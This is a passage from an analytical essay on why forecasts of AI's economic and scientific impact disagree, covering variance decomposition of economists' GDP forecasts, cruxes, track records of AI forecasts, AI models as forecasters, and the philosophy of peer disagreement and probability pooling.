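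They then considered what would happen if someone picked a scenario at random, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve. The answer would vary from one draw to the next for four reasons. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, gives the share that each contributes:

| Source of variation in economists' GDP forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's doubt about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
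| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's doubt about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

About 84% of the variation for 2030 comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts, and the other 16.4% comes from disagreement between them. Nearly all of that disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3% is about AI capability. The other groups and the other economic outcomes show the same pattern.

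The method could have produced a different result. Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Without rapid progress, both expect about 2% growth. In this example, disagreement about capability accounts for 11% of the variation and disagreement about effects accounts for 3%.

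In the invented example, rapid progress adds roughly four to six percentage points to growth, while the real economists expect it to add about one. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. The higher probability is three times the lower one, but if rapid progress adds only one point, the gap between them changes expected growth by 0.13 points.

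A comparison with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, supports this. In February 2026, LEAP gave its members a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice the main sample's figure, but forecast the same overall growth for 2030, 2.5%.

Even so, I wouldn't attribute the disagreement to the effects of *highly capable* AI, as the paper's abstract does. Only about a third of the 16.1% comes from the rapid scenario. The rest comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where economists may disagree about trade or ageing as much as about AI. Combining these two scenarios also hides some disagreement about capability, but probably not much, since the economists' median growth forecasts for them differ by only 0.6 points.

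Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may have imagined different things when they read the same scenario. The written answers suggest this problem was limited, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

LEAP's researchers found a more even split on their own questions, with individuals' own uncertainty and disagreement between them each accounting for about half of the variation. One plausible reason is that there are decades of data on GDP growth, which Karger's survey displayed prominently, whereas many questions about AI have little historical data. Disagreement also tends to grow for dates further in the future, and it accounts for 62% of the variation in AI experts' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050.

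### The case that capability explains the gap

The economist Tom Cunningham had reached the opposite conclusion in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025): "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He compared 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

The extreme forecasts fit his view. Acemoglu gets 0.07 by assuming little automation within ten years. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year by assuming that AI can do every task within twenty. The 30% figure comes from GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI automates most tasks within two decades. Its lead author says he does not expect 30% growth over the next ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also starts its account of the gap between Acemoglu and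 Korinek with the question of which jobs AI can automate.

But other entries on Cunningham's list fit his view less well. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula without assuming transformative AI, but they read the evidence on the formula's inputs differently and got 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure.

GATE also predicts 12% growth when AI has automated only 40% of tasks, while Karger's economists expect 3.3% if AI surpasses people at most tasks. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), at the Anthropic Institute, model an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Some of this difference is about adoption, since GATE and the Anthropic scenario describe work that AI *does* and Karger's scenarios describe work that it *could* do. But adoption is one of the economic questions that Cunningham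 thought mattered less.

Both conclusions could be right, but about different people. Cunningham's list includes forecasters who think very capable AI would transform the economy, so their forecasts depend almost entirely on whether it arrives. Karger's sample contains few such people, as the paper acknowledges. Ana and Ben ran into the same problem, since the importance of capability depended on whose view of its effects came first.

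### From the economy to science

Karger's study is about the US economy, and nobody in it forecast a speedup factor for science, so the 16.1% and 0.3% should not be applied to science. Ana thinks very capable AI would make research 10x faster instead of 1.2x. People who share her view but disagree about the chance of such AI will have very different forecasts. Disagreement about capability probably matters more for science than for GDP.

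The rapid scenario also assumes that AI can shrink research projects from years to months, which is part of what a forecast about science would have to establish. A respondent who doubted this because experiments are slow would have had to express that doubt by giving the scenario a low probability. A survey about science should treat it as a doubt about AI's effects.

The method does carry over, as does the warning that people who agree about AI may still disagree about its consequences. Some of the disagreement about growth may even be about science. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper, economists saw faster research as the way AI could contribute most to growth. The respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs.

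A survey about the speed of science could describe AI only by its skills, such as planning a year-long project as well as a leading biologist. It would ask how likely AI is to have those skills by 2030, and then how many of a fixed list of unsolved problems researchers will have solved by 2037 if it does and if it doesn't. Answers from people who run experiments would be especially useful, because they know more than economists do about what delays experiments.

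### Cruxes

Once people know which part of a forecast they disagree about, they can look for a *crux*, a question whose answer would bring their forecasts much closer together. In a pilot published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested several possible cruxes with ten superforecasters and eight people they called experts, who had experience in AI research or AI forecasting.

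The main question was whether AI progress would become three times faster. METR measured progress by *effective compute*, which counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power and algorithms that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Progress would count as three times faster if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grew by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

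The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups then forecast again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%, narrowing the gap from 12 percentage points to 2.5.

High scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, did little to change either group's views, because many participants already expected AI to master those tasks by 2027.

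*Bayes' rule* says how far a result should move someone. It is simplest with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the forecast comes true ÷ chance of the result if it doesn't)

The superforecasters went from 8% to 18% (odds of 0.087 to 0.22). They therefore treated success on month-long projects as about 2.5 times as likely in a world where AI progress triples as in a world where it doesn't. The experts' odds went from 0.25 to 0.258, a ratio of 1.03. If they had interpreted the evidence as the superforecasters did, they would have moved from 20% to 39%, and the gap between the groups would have grown to 21 points. The two groups converged only because the experts hardly changed their forecast, either because they already expected AI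 to succeed or because they thought success would be weak evidence of acceleration.

METR concluded that seeing whether AI can compete with people on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement. I think this is true only if AI succeeds. A forecaster's current probability has to be the average of what she would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. If success would raise it, failure must lower it. Suppose both groups give AI a 30% chance of succeeding, a figure chosen for illustration:

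| Chance that AI progress triples | Now | If AI succeeds | If AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 3.7% |
| Gap | 12 points | 2.5 points | 16.1 points |

Failure would move them further apart. The average gap, weighting success by 30% and failure by 70%, is still 12 points. In general, if two people agree on how likely each answer is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average.

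The best crux is therefore a question on which people expect different answers but agree about what each answer would mean. For example, both groups might give threefold acceleration a 32% chance if AI succeeded and 2% if it failed. If the experts think success is 60% likely and the superforecasters 20%, their current forecasts are 20% and 8%, as in the pilot. Once they learned whether AI had succeeded, both groups would give the same forecast.

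Ana and Ben could look for a crux of this kind about AI's effect on research. One candidate is whether a drug regulator will accept a computer model of patients in place of part of a late-stage trial by 2032. This question would work if Ana expects that to happen and Ben doesn't, and if they agree on how much it would speed up medicine. If Ben thinks new bottlenecks would cancel the gain, they should look for a question about those bottlenecks instead.

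METR warned that some of the pilot's medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The pilot had eight experts, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the result.

### Disagreements that survive discussion

The pilot also covered four extreme social events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times faster, but their forecasts remained far apart. Most experts thought such acceleration implied AI that was generally as capable as people. The superforecasters were divided on this, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

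The institute had seen something similar in 2023, in an earlier *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants had opposing views on whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group, all experts on AI or on extreme risks, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They spent weeks exchanging arguments and looking for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, but neither group moved much towards the other. They expected one of the best cruxes they found to close only about one point of the 20-point gap.

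By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would move from 0.12% to 20% only on evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For the superforecasters in the METR pilot, the month-long research projects had a ratio of 2.5. A sceptic would need about six independent results of that strength to reach a combined ratio of 200, and results about AI are rarely independent.

The participants had been chosen because they disagreed, so the project may exaggerate how stubborn people usually are. The two groups were closer when asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. This suggests that much of their disagreement was about how soon and how completely AI could change the world.

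A difference in general outlook is a likely reason when people agree about the technology and have heard each other's arguments but still disagree widely. Some forecasters start from how rarely the world changes abruptly and want strong evidence before they expect an exception, while others start from what a new technology could do and ask what would stop it. One way to check is to ask both sides about dramatic changes unrelated to AI, such as cheap fusion power by 2040 or a war between major powers. If the person who doubts a compressed century also gives these unusually low probabilities, at least part of the disagreement is probably not about AI or biology.

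## How well past forecasts of AI progress have done

If two people disagree because of their general outlook, more argument may not help, but we can ask whose outlook has predicted AI progress better so far. Several groups have made numerical forecasts of AI progress since 2020, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance:

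- if it rains, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
- if it stays dry, she scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 100% instead, it is 0.30, because she would score 1 on a dry day.

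Brier scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions, since anyone can get close to zero, the best possible score, by choosing easy ones. Many published records don't meet this condition. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. Few commentators check their predictions at all, but the report's writers chose the questions and graded the answers themselves, so a hit rate of 48% could mean either poor judgement or bold predictions.

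### Too slow on benchmarks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by the time of its analysis. On AI, both groups were much too cautious:

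| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row is scored as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would get by always forecasting 50%.

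These scores make both groups look less accurate than they were. All four results came from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than four separate ones. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

Both groups also made the opposite mistake about climate technology, where they expected too much progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Individual participants were no more accurate than a rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't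 happen.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly expert panel, has also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its members forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030 almost as soon as the survey closed.

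But the 33% means GPT-5.2 solved 5 of 15 problems. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. With so few problems, luck matters. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. If ten such models tried and their luck was independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would score that high. The forecast was still wrong, because the question asked about the best score and the forecasters should have allowed for lucky ones. But the miss doesn't show that AI had made five years of progress in a few weeks.

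A forecast from spring 2026 has fared similarly. The panel predicted the length of the longest software tasks, measured by the time skilled people need, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

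Detailed models can also forecast progress that is too slow. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built one to estimate when training an AI system as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would become affordable, and put even odds on such AI by about 2050. According to a later retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the comments on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing power but underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. Her figure came mainly from a study of an image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy improvements. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input.

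### Too fast on what AI would change

*AI 2027* is probably the best-known forecast that predicted faster progress than has occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, so the scenario was never the whole group's best guess.

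The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of the scenario took about 18 months. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October rather than in June as predicted, but its annualised revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

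The 65% depends on how the AI Futures Project combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to stop those from dominating. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Later in 2026 the group put the pace at 70% to 90%, but it had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from the change of method. The group said its biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI. It also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects under state control, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

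The prediction most relevant to the speed of science did badly. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would make the leading company's work on AI software go 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The same team later estimated that the speedup at the end of 2025 was roughly what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. In a reply on the newsletter Second Thoughts, one of the team members who graded the predictions explained that progress on this one had been only 17% as fast as predicted, mostly because the team had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

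Other forecasts for 2027 are still open. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in a 2024 essay that AI would match people at most intellectual work by 2027. In *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard named after the essay, a forum writer judged three of Aschenbrenner's main predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one wrong, which was that freely available models would fall far behind.

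In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, American hospitals still train radiologists and struggle to hire enough of them, even though regulators have cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology. In 2025 Hinton said he had been thinking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Besides reading scans, radiologists perform procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

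In drug development, a promise can hold for one stage and fail at the next. In 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner announced what they called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They said that finding it had taken less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. They abandoned the drug after its first trial. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed. The lack of approvals is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because a drug candidate usually takes 12 years to reach patients. Even a successful drug from 2020 would not arrive until about 2032.

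### Testing the pattern

These cases suggest that forecasters underrate how fast AI will improve on benchmarks, while AI's promoters overrate how soon it will change anything else. A survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 offers a partial test. The website AI Digest collected answers from 421 people, mostly in the early years of a career in AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with what happened:

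| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
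| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On benchmarks, these forecasters were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Their largest error was underestimating AI revenue by nearly half, even though they expected more from AI than almost anyone. They overestimated public concern, as did *AI 2027*.

So the pattern holds only in part. Broad panels have underestimated progress on benchmarks, but people who follow AI closely have forecast it fairly well. Promoters have overestimated effects that require hospitals, regulators or research teams to change how they work, yet even enthusiasts underestimated AI revenue. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, so it can grow before they see any benefit. Epoch quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who says that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as slowly as sceptics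 predict. Epoch largely agrees but thinks revenue may be an exception.

These conclusions rest on about ten cases, and the most famous forecasts are famous partly because they were wrong. Forecasting faster science seems more like Hinton's forecast about radiologists than like forecasting revenue, because faster science also depends on people and institutions changing how they do their part of the work.

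### Forecasts that keep moving

Forecasters are still revising their dates by years. The *AI 2027* team moved its dates back during 2025 and has since moved them forward. The team now tracks the arrival of an "automated coder", which is AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his forward by a similar amount. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier again and clarified that they assume AI progresses as fast as technology allows, with no government slowing it down.

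The forecast from Kokotajlo's simplest method is sensitive to a few guesses. He estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies 2x as fast and that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months. He expects an automated coder when the speedup reaches 20x. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If the speedup today is instead 1.2x, the higher of METR's recent measurements, it takes about 33 months. If the speedup is 2x but the gain doubles every ten months, it takes about 42 months. The five-month figure relies heavily on what Anthropic's employees report about their own productivity.

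Metaculus asks when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI system, one that can, among other things, pass a version of the Turing test and learn a classic video game. In early 2020 its users expected this around 2051. By the time of The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the forecast had come forward to January 2026, a date that passed without the question resolving. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and later copies of the site show where the median went next:

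| Date of forecast | Median arrival | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 22 months |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | 24 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | 11 months |

Between June and October, Metaculus's median forecast for the arrival of a fully general AI system moved from February 2033 to November 2030. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared in that period and may explain some of the change.

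A plan that depends on the exact date shouldn't give much weight to a median that can move by more than two years in four months, even though forecasters ought to respond to news. In October, forecasters put a quarter of the probability for weakly general AI on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed, so some of the uncertainty must be about whether existing systems already meet the criteria.

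LEAP's members have also revised their forecasts in both directions. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. The average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

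### Allowing for incentives

Most people who make public forecasts about AI have something at stake. Company leaders need investors and recruits, and the promise of a compressed century attracts both. A critic who has built a reputation on calling AI overrated would be embarrassed to change sides. People who expect AI to matter are also more likely to work on it, so a survey of AI experts would lean towards large effects even if everyone answered honestly. Murphy and colleagues point out that the vast majority of the LEAP panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI laboratories predict. However, the panel's benchmark forecasts tended to be too low.

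It makes sense to put less weight on how confident such people sound. Suppose a chief executive has a 95% chance of predicting a compressed century if one is coming, and an 80% chance if one isn't. By Bayes' rule, a listener who gave the compression a 20% chance should raise that to only about 23% after hearing the prediction. The executive may be sincere, but the prediction is weak evidence because they would probably have made it either way.

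Other people can check an argument, regardless of who makes it. Whether a small number of scientists make most of the great discoveries doesn't depend on whether Amodei owns shares in an AI company. Company leaders also see new models before anyone else, so ignoring them would waste information. Statements against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's admission that it sees no sustained doubling in the pace of its own research, deserve extra weight.

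Forecasters can have incentives other than money. *AI 2027* comes from forecasters whose reputations are tied to short timelines, and who acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. But they also gave their own scenario an unflattering grade and published the data behind it, which lets others correct for any bias.

### AI models as forecasters

AI models have no careers to protect, although they may pick up biases from what people write. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well six models could predict scientific results. Its test set, CUSP, covers 4,760 advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, mostly in biology, AI and medicine. The main results concern advances that came after each model's training data ended.

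The models were good at predicting how scientists would solve a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the right approach from four options 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But all six models were right only about half the time when predicting whether a particular result would appear by a given date, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. They were also overconfident on these questions, with an average gap of 16 to 31 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy.

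In one question, GPT-5.4 had to predict whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a new type of opioid compound strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. It wrongly answered no, and it also answered yes to an altered version of the claim that was false. When asked for a date, it predicted November 2029, almost four years too late.

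All six models tended to predict dates that were too late, with median errors of between four months and more than two years. Wu and colleagues see this as a systematic tendency to underestimate the speed of science. Even a perfect forecaster would show some of this bias, because the date questions covered only advances that had already happened by March 2026. For example, if ten discoveries each have an even chance of arriving within two years, a sensible forecaster would give two years as the median for all ten. If five arrive in time and the test includes only those, her forecasts will look too pessimistic. Questions set in advance avoid this problem. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues asked when AI would reach 83% on a computer-use benchmark. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted. But this is a single case, and it concerns AI progress rather than biology.

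In a small comparison covering 100 advances in AI, people given the same evidence as GPT-4o correctly answered about 73% of the yes-or-no questions, against 52.5% for the model. The participants answered after the events, so they may have half-remembered some, even though Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

A different test gives a much more favourable picture. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks AI models and people for probabilities of future events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the median superforecast, though the margins of error overlap a lot. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of such claims, includes one comparison in which AI had a Brier score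 of 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111 (lower is better). The reviewers don't think the results so far prove that any AI system equals a superforecaster, and they want more tests on events that haven't happened yet.

Many ForecastBench questions come from databases of things like share prices, as Epoch AI explains, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. Good Judgment has a motive to object because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but anyone can check its claim. On the market questions, forecasters saw the current market price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had convincingly beaten that price, so anyone could have matched the best of them by copying it.

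The two tests used different models, but the difference in results is probably due in large part to the kind of question asked. Last year's share prices are a good guide to how far a price is likely to move this month, but there is no similar record for predicting whether a new kind of opioid will work in mice.

### From short questions to a ten-year one

Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has also given little guidance about whose long-term views to trust. The 2022 tournament's organisers hoped it would, but they found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected it later. Cotra came third out of 421 in that survey, five years after building a long-range model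 with a large error in one of its main inputs.

Even questions about 2030 may not do much to show whether superforecasters or domain experts understood AI better. One question in the tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AI as generally capable as people exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median domain expert 9%, although only five domain experts answered, according to Rose Hadshar's write-up. If he hasn't, both groups will have almost perfect Brier scores, 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he has, both will have very bad scores, 0.98 and 0.83.

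The records are most useful for forecasting AI's capabilities over the next year or two. Progress on benchmarks will probably be faster than a broad panel's median forecast. Applying the same correction to a ten-year forecast about science would be a mistake, because the tournament's participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress on hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines. Science in 2036 will depend both on software that improves in months and on laboratories, factories and clinical trials that take years, so the two errors could partly cancel out. A record of accurate predictions about how long trials take, how quickly patients enrol and which drugs win approval would be the most relevant, but none of the forecasters above has published one.

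## Combining forecasts that conflict

Nobody can yet tell from track records whose ten-year forecast for science to trust, so anyone who consults several experts may be left with conflicting numbers. The experts have a similar problem, since each knows that other well-informed people disagree. Philosophers have debated how much such disagreement should change a person's mind, and their answers affect whether and how to combine the forecasts.

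### When someone equally well informed disagrees

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagreed, each was right about as often as the other. Christensen thinks they should treat the two answers as about equally likely. He applies the same reasoning to two meteorologists with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55% and 45%. On his view, which is called *conciliatory*, each should move towards the other's estimate.

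*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends a strict version, in which you give the opinion of an equally good judge the same weight as your own. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results, and whenever you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70. You would then conclude that you are the better judge, which Elga considers absurd because your only evidence would be that your friend kept disagreeing with you.

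Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that equal weighting makes the original evidence irrelevant. In one of his cases, two people study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%, and arrive at 80% and 20%. Equal weighting moves both to 50%, so the person who read the evidence correctly has to move as far as the one who misread it. In another case the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. Once they meet and settle on 80%, the equal weight view counts that as the reasonable belief. Two enthusiasts who overrate the same AI demonstration could talk each other into confidence this way.

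Kelly argues instead that both the original evidence and the disagreement count. A mathematician with a valid proof should become less sure of it if her colleagues independently reject it, but the proof still gives her some reason to believe the result. As more people judge the evidence independently, their opinions increasingly outweigh it, so with a large enough crowd Kelly's view and Elga's lead to nearly the same conclusion.

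The main difficulty for Kelly is that people who misread the evidence usually feel as sure as people who read it correctly. Telling them that the better reader may stay closer to her original view doesn't help, because they disagree about who that is. Kelly replies that people can inspect each other's reasoning, whereas someone with two conflicting thermometers can only compare the readings. Inspecting reasoning works well when there is a definite mistake to find, as in arithmetic, but less well for forecasts about 2036, where both sides may know each other's arguments and still weigh them differently.

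The conciliatory view also faces a problem when people disagree about the view itself. The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that equal weighting is a philosophical position, and that able philosophers reject it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that a rule to give ground on everything becomes incoherent when the dispute is about disagreement, so he recommends giving ground on many subjects but not on that one.

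### Experts who know different things

These arguments are about *peers*, whom Elga defines as people you would expect to be right as often as you if you disagreed. The other philosophers usually add that peers have the same evidence. The forecasters of AI-driven science hardly fit that description, because each lacks evidence that the others have. Amodei sees new models before they are released, Knudsen knows how long it takes to recruit patients, and Acemoglu studies how firms adopt technology.

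When people hold different evidence, they can often do better than averaging their forecasts. Elga gives the example of someone who trusts a weather forecaster but has secretly seeded the clouds. The forecaster gives rain a 5% chance. The cloud-seeder should ask what chance she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her 5% or average it with his own number.

The equivalent here is to ask each expert for a conditional forecast that takes the other's knowledge as given. AI researchers could estimate the chance of very capable AI by 2035, and people who run experiments could estimate how much such AI would speed up their work. If the AI researchers say 40%, and the experimenters put the chance of a fivefold speedup at 25% with such AI and 1% without it, the combined probability is:

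0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 10.6%

Nobody had to answer a question outside their field. The method still needs a way to combine the answers within each group, and it assumes people agree on who the relevant experts are.

Critics say equal weighting would force people to suspend judgement on almost every controversial subject. Elga replies that in messy disputes people rarely count their opponents as peers. His example is Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion. If Ann set all these questions aside, she would have no basis for judging Beth's reliability. People who disagree about whether the world ever changes abruptly may be in the same position, with each side seeing the other's general outlook as a reason to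 discount its forecasts.

Kelly accepts that an outsider who can't examine the evidence, and knows only that two equally well-informed people give probabilities of 20% and 80%, can reasonably settle on 50%. Most people who read forecasts about AI and science are close to that position, so the choice of pooling rule matters.

### Three ways to pool 2%, 10% and 60%

*Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one by a fixed rule. Say three experts give a compressed century chances of 2%, 10% and 60%. The most common rules give quite different results:

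| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 24% |
| Median | The middle forecast | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p / (1 − p) | 13% |

For the geometric mean, the three probabilities become odds of 0.0204, 0.111 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0034, and its cube root is 0.15. Converting back to a probability gives 0.15/1.15, or 13%.

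The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one expert has the correct probability and you have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which one expert says 1% and another says 10%. If each expert is right half the time, out of 1,000 such events, 500 have a 10% chance and 500 have a 1% chance. About 55 will happen, or 5.5%, which is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds gives only 3.2%.

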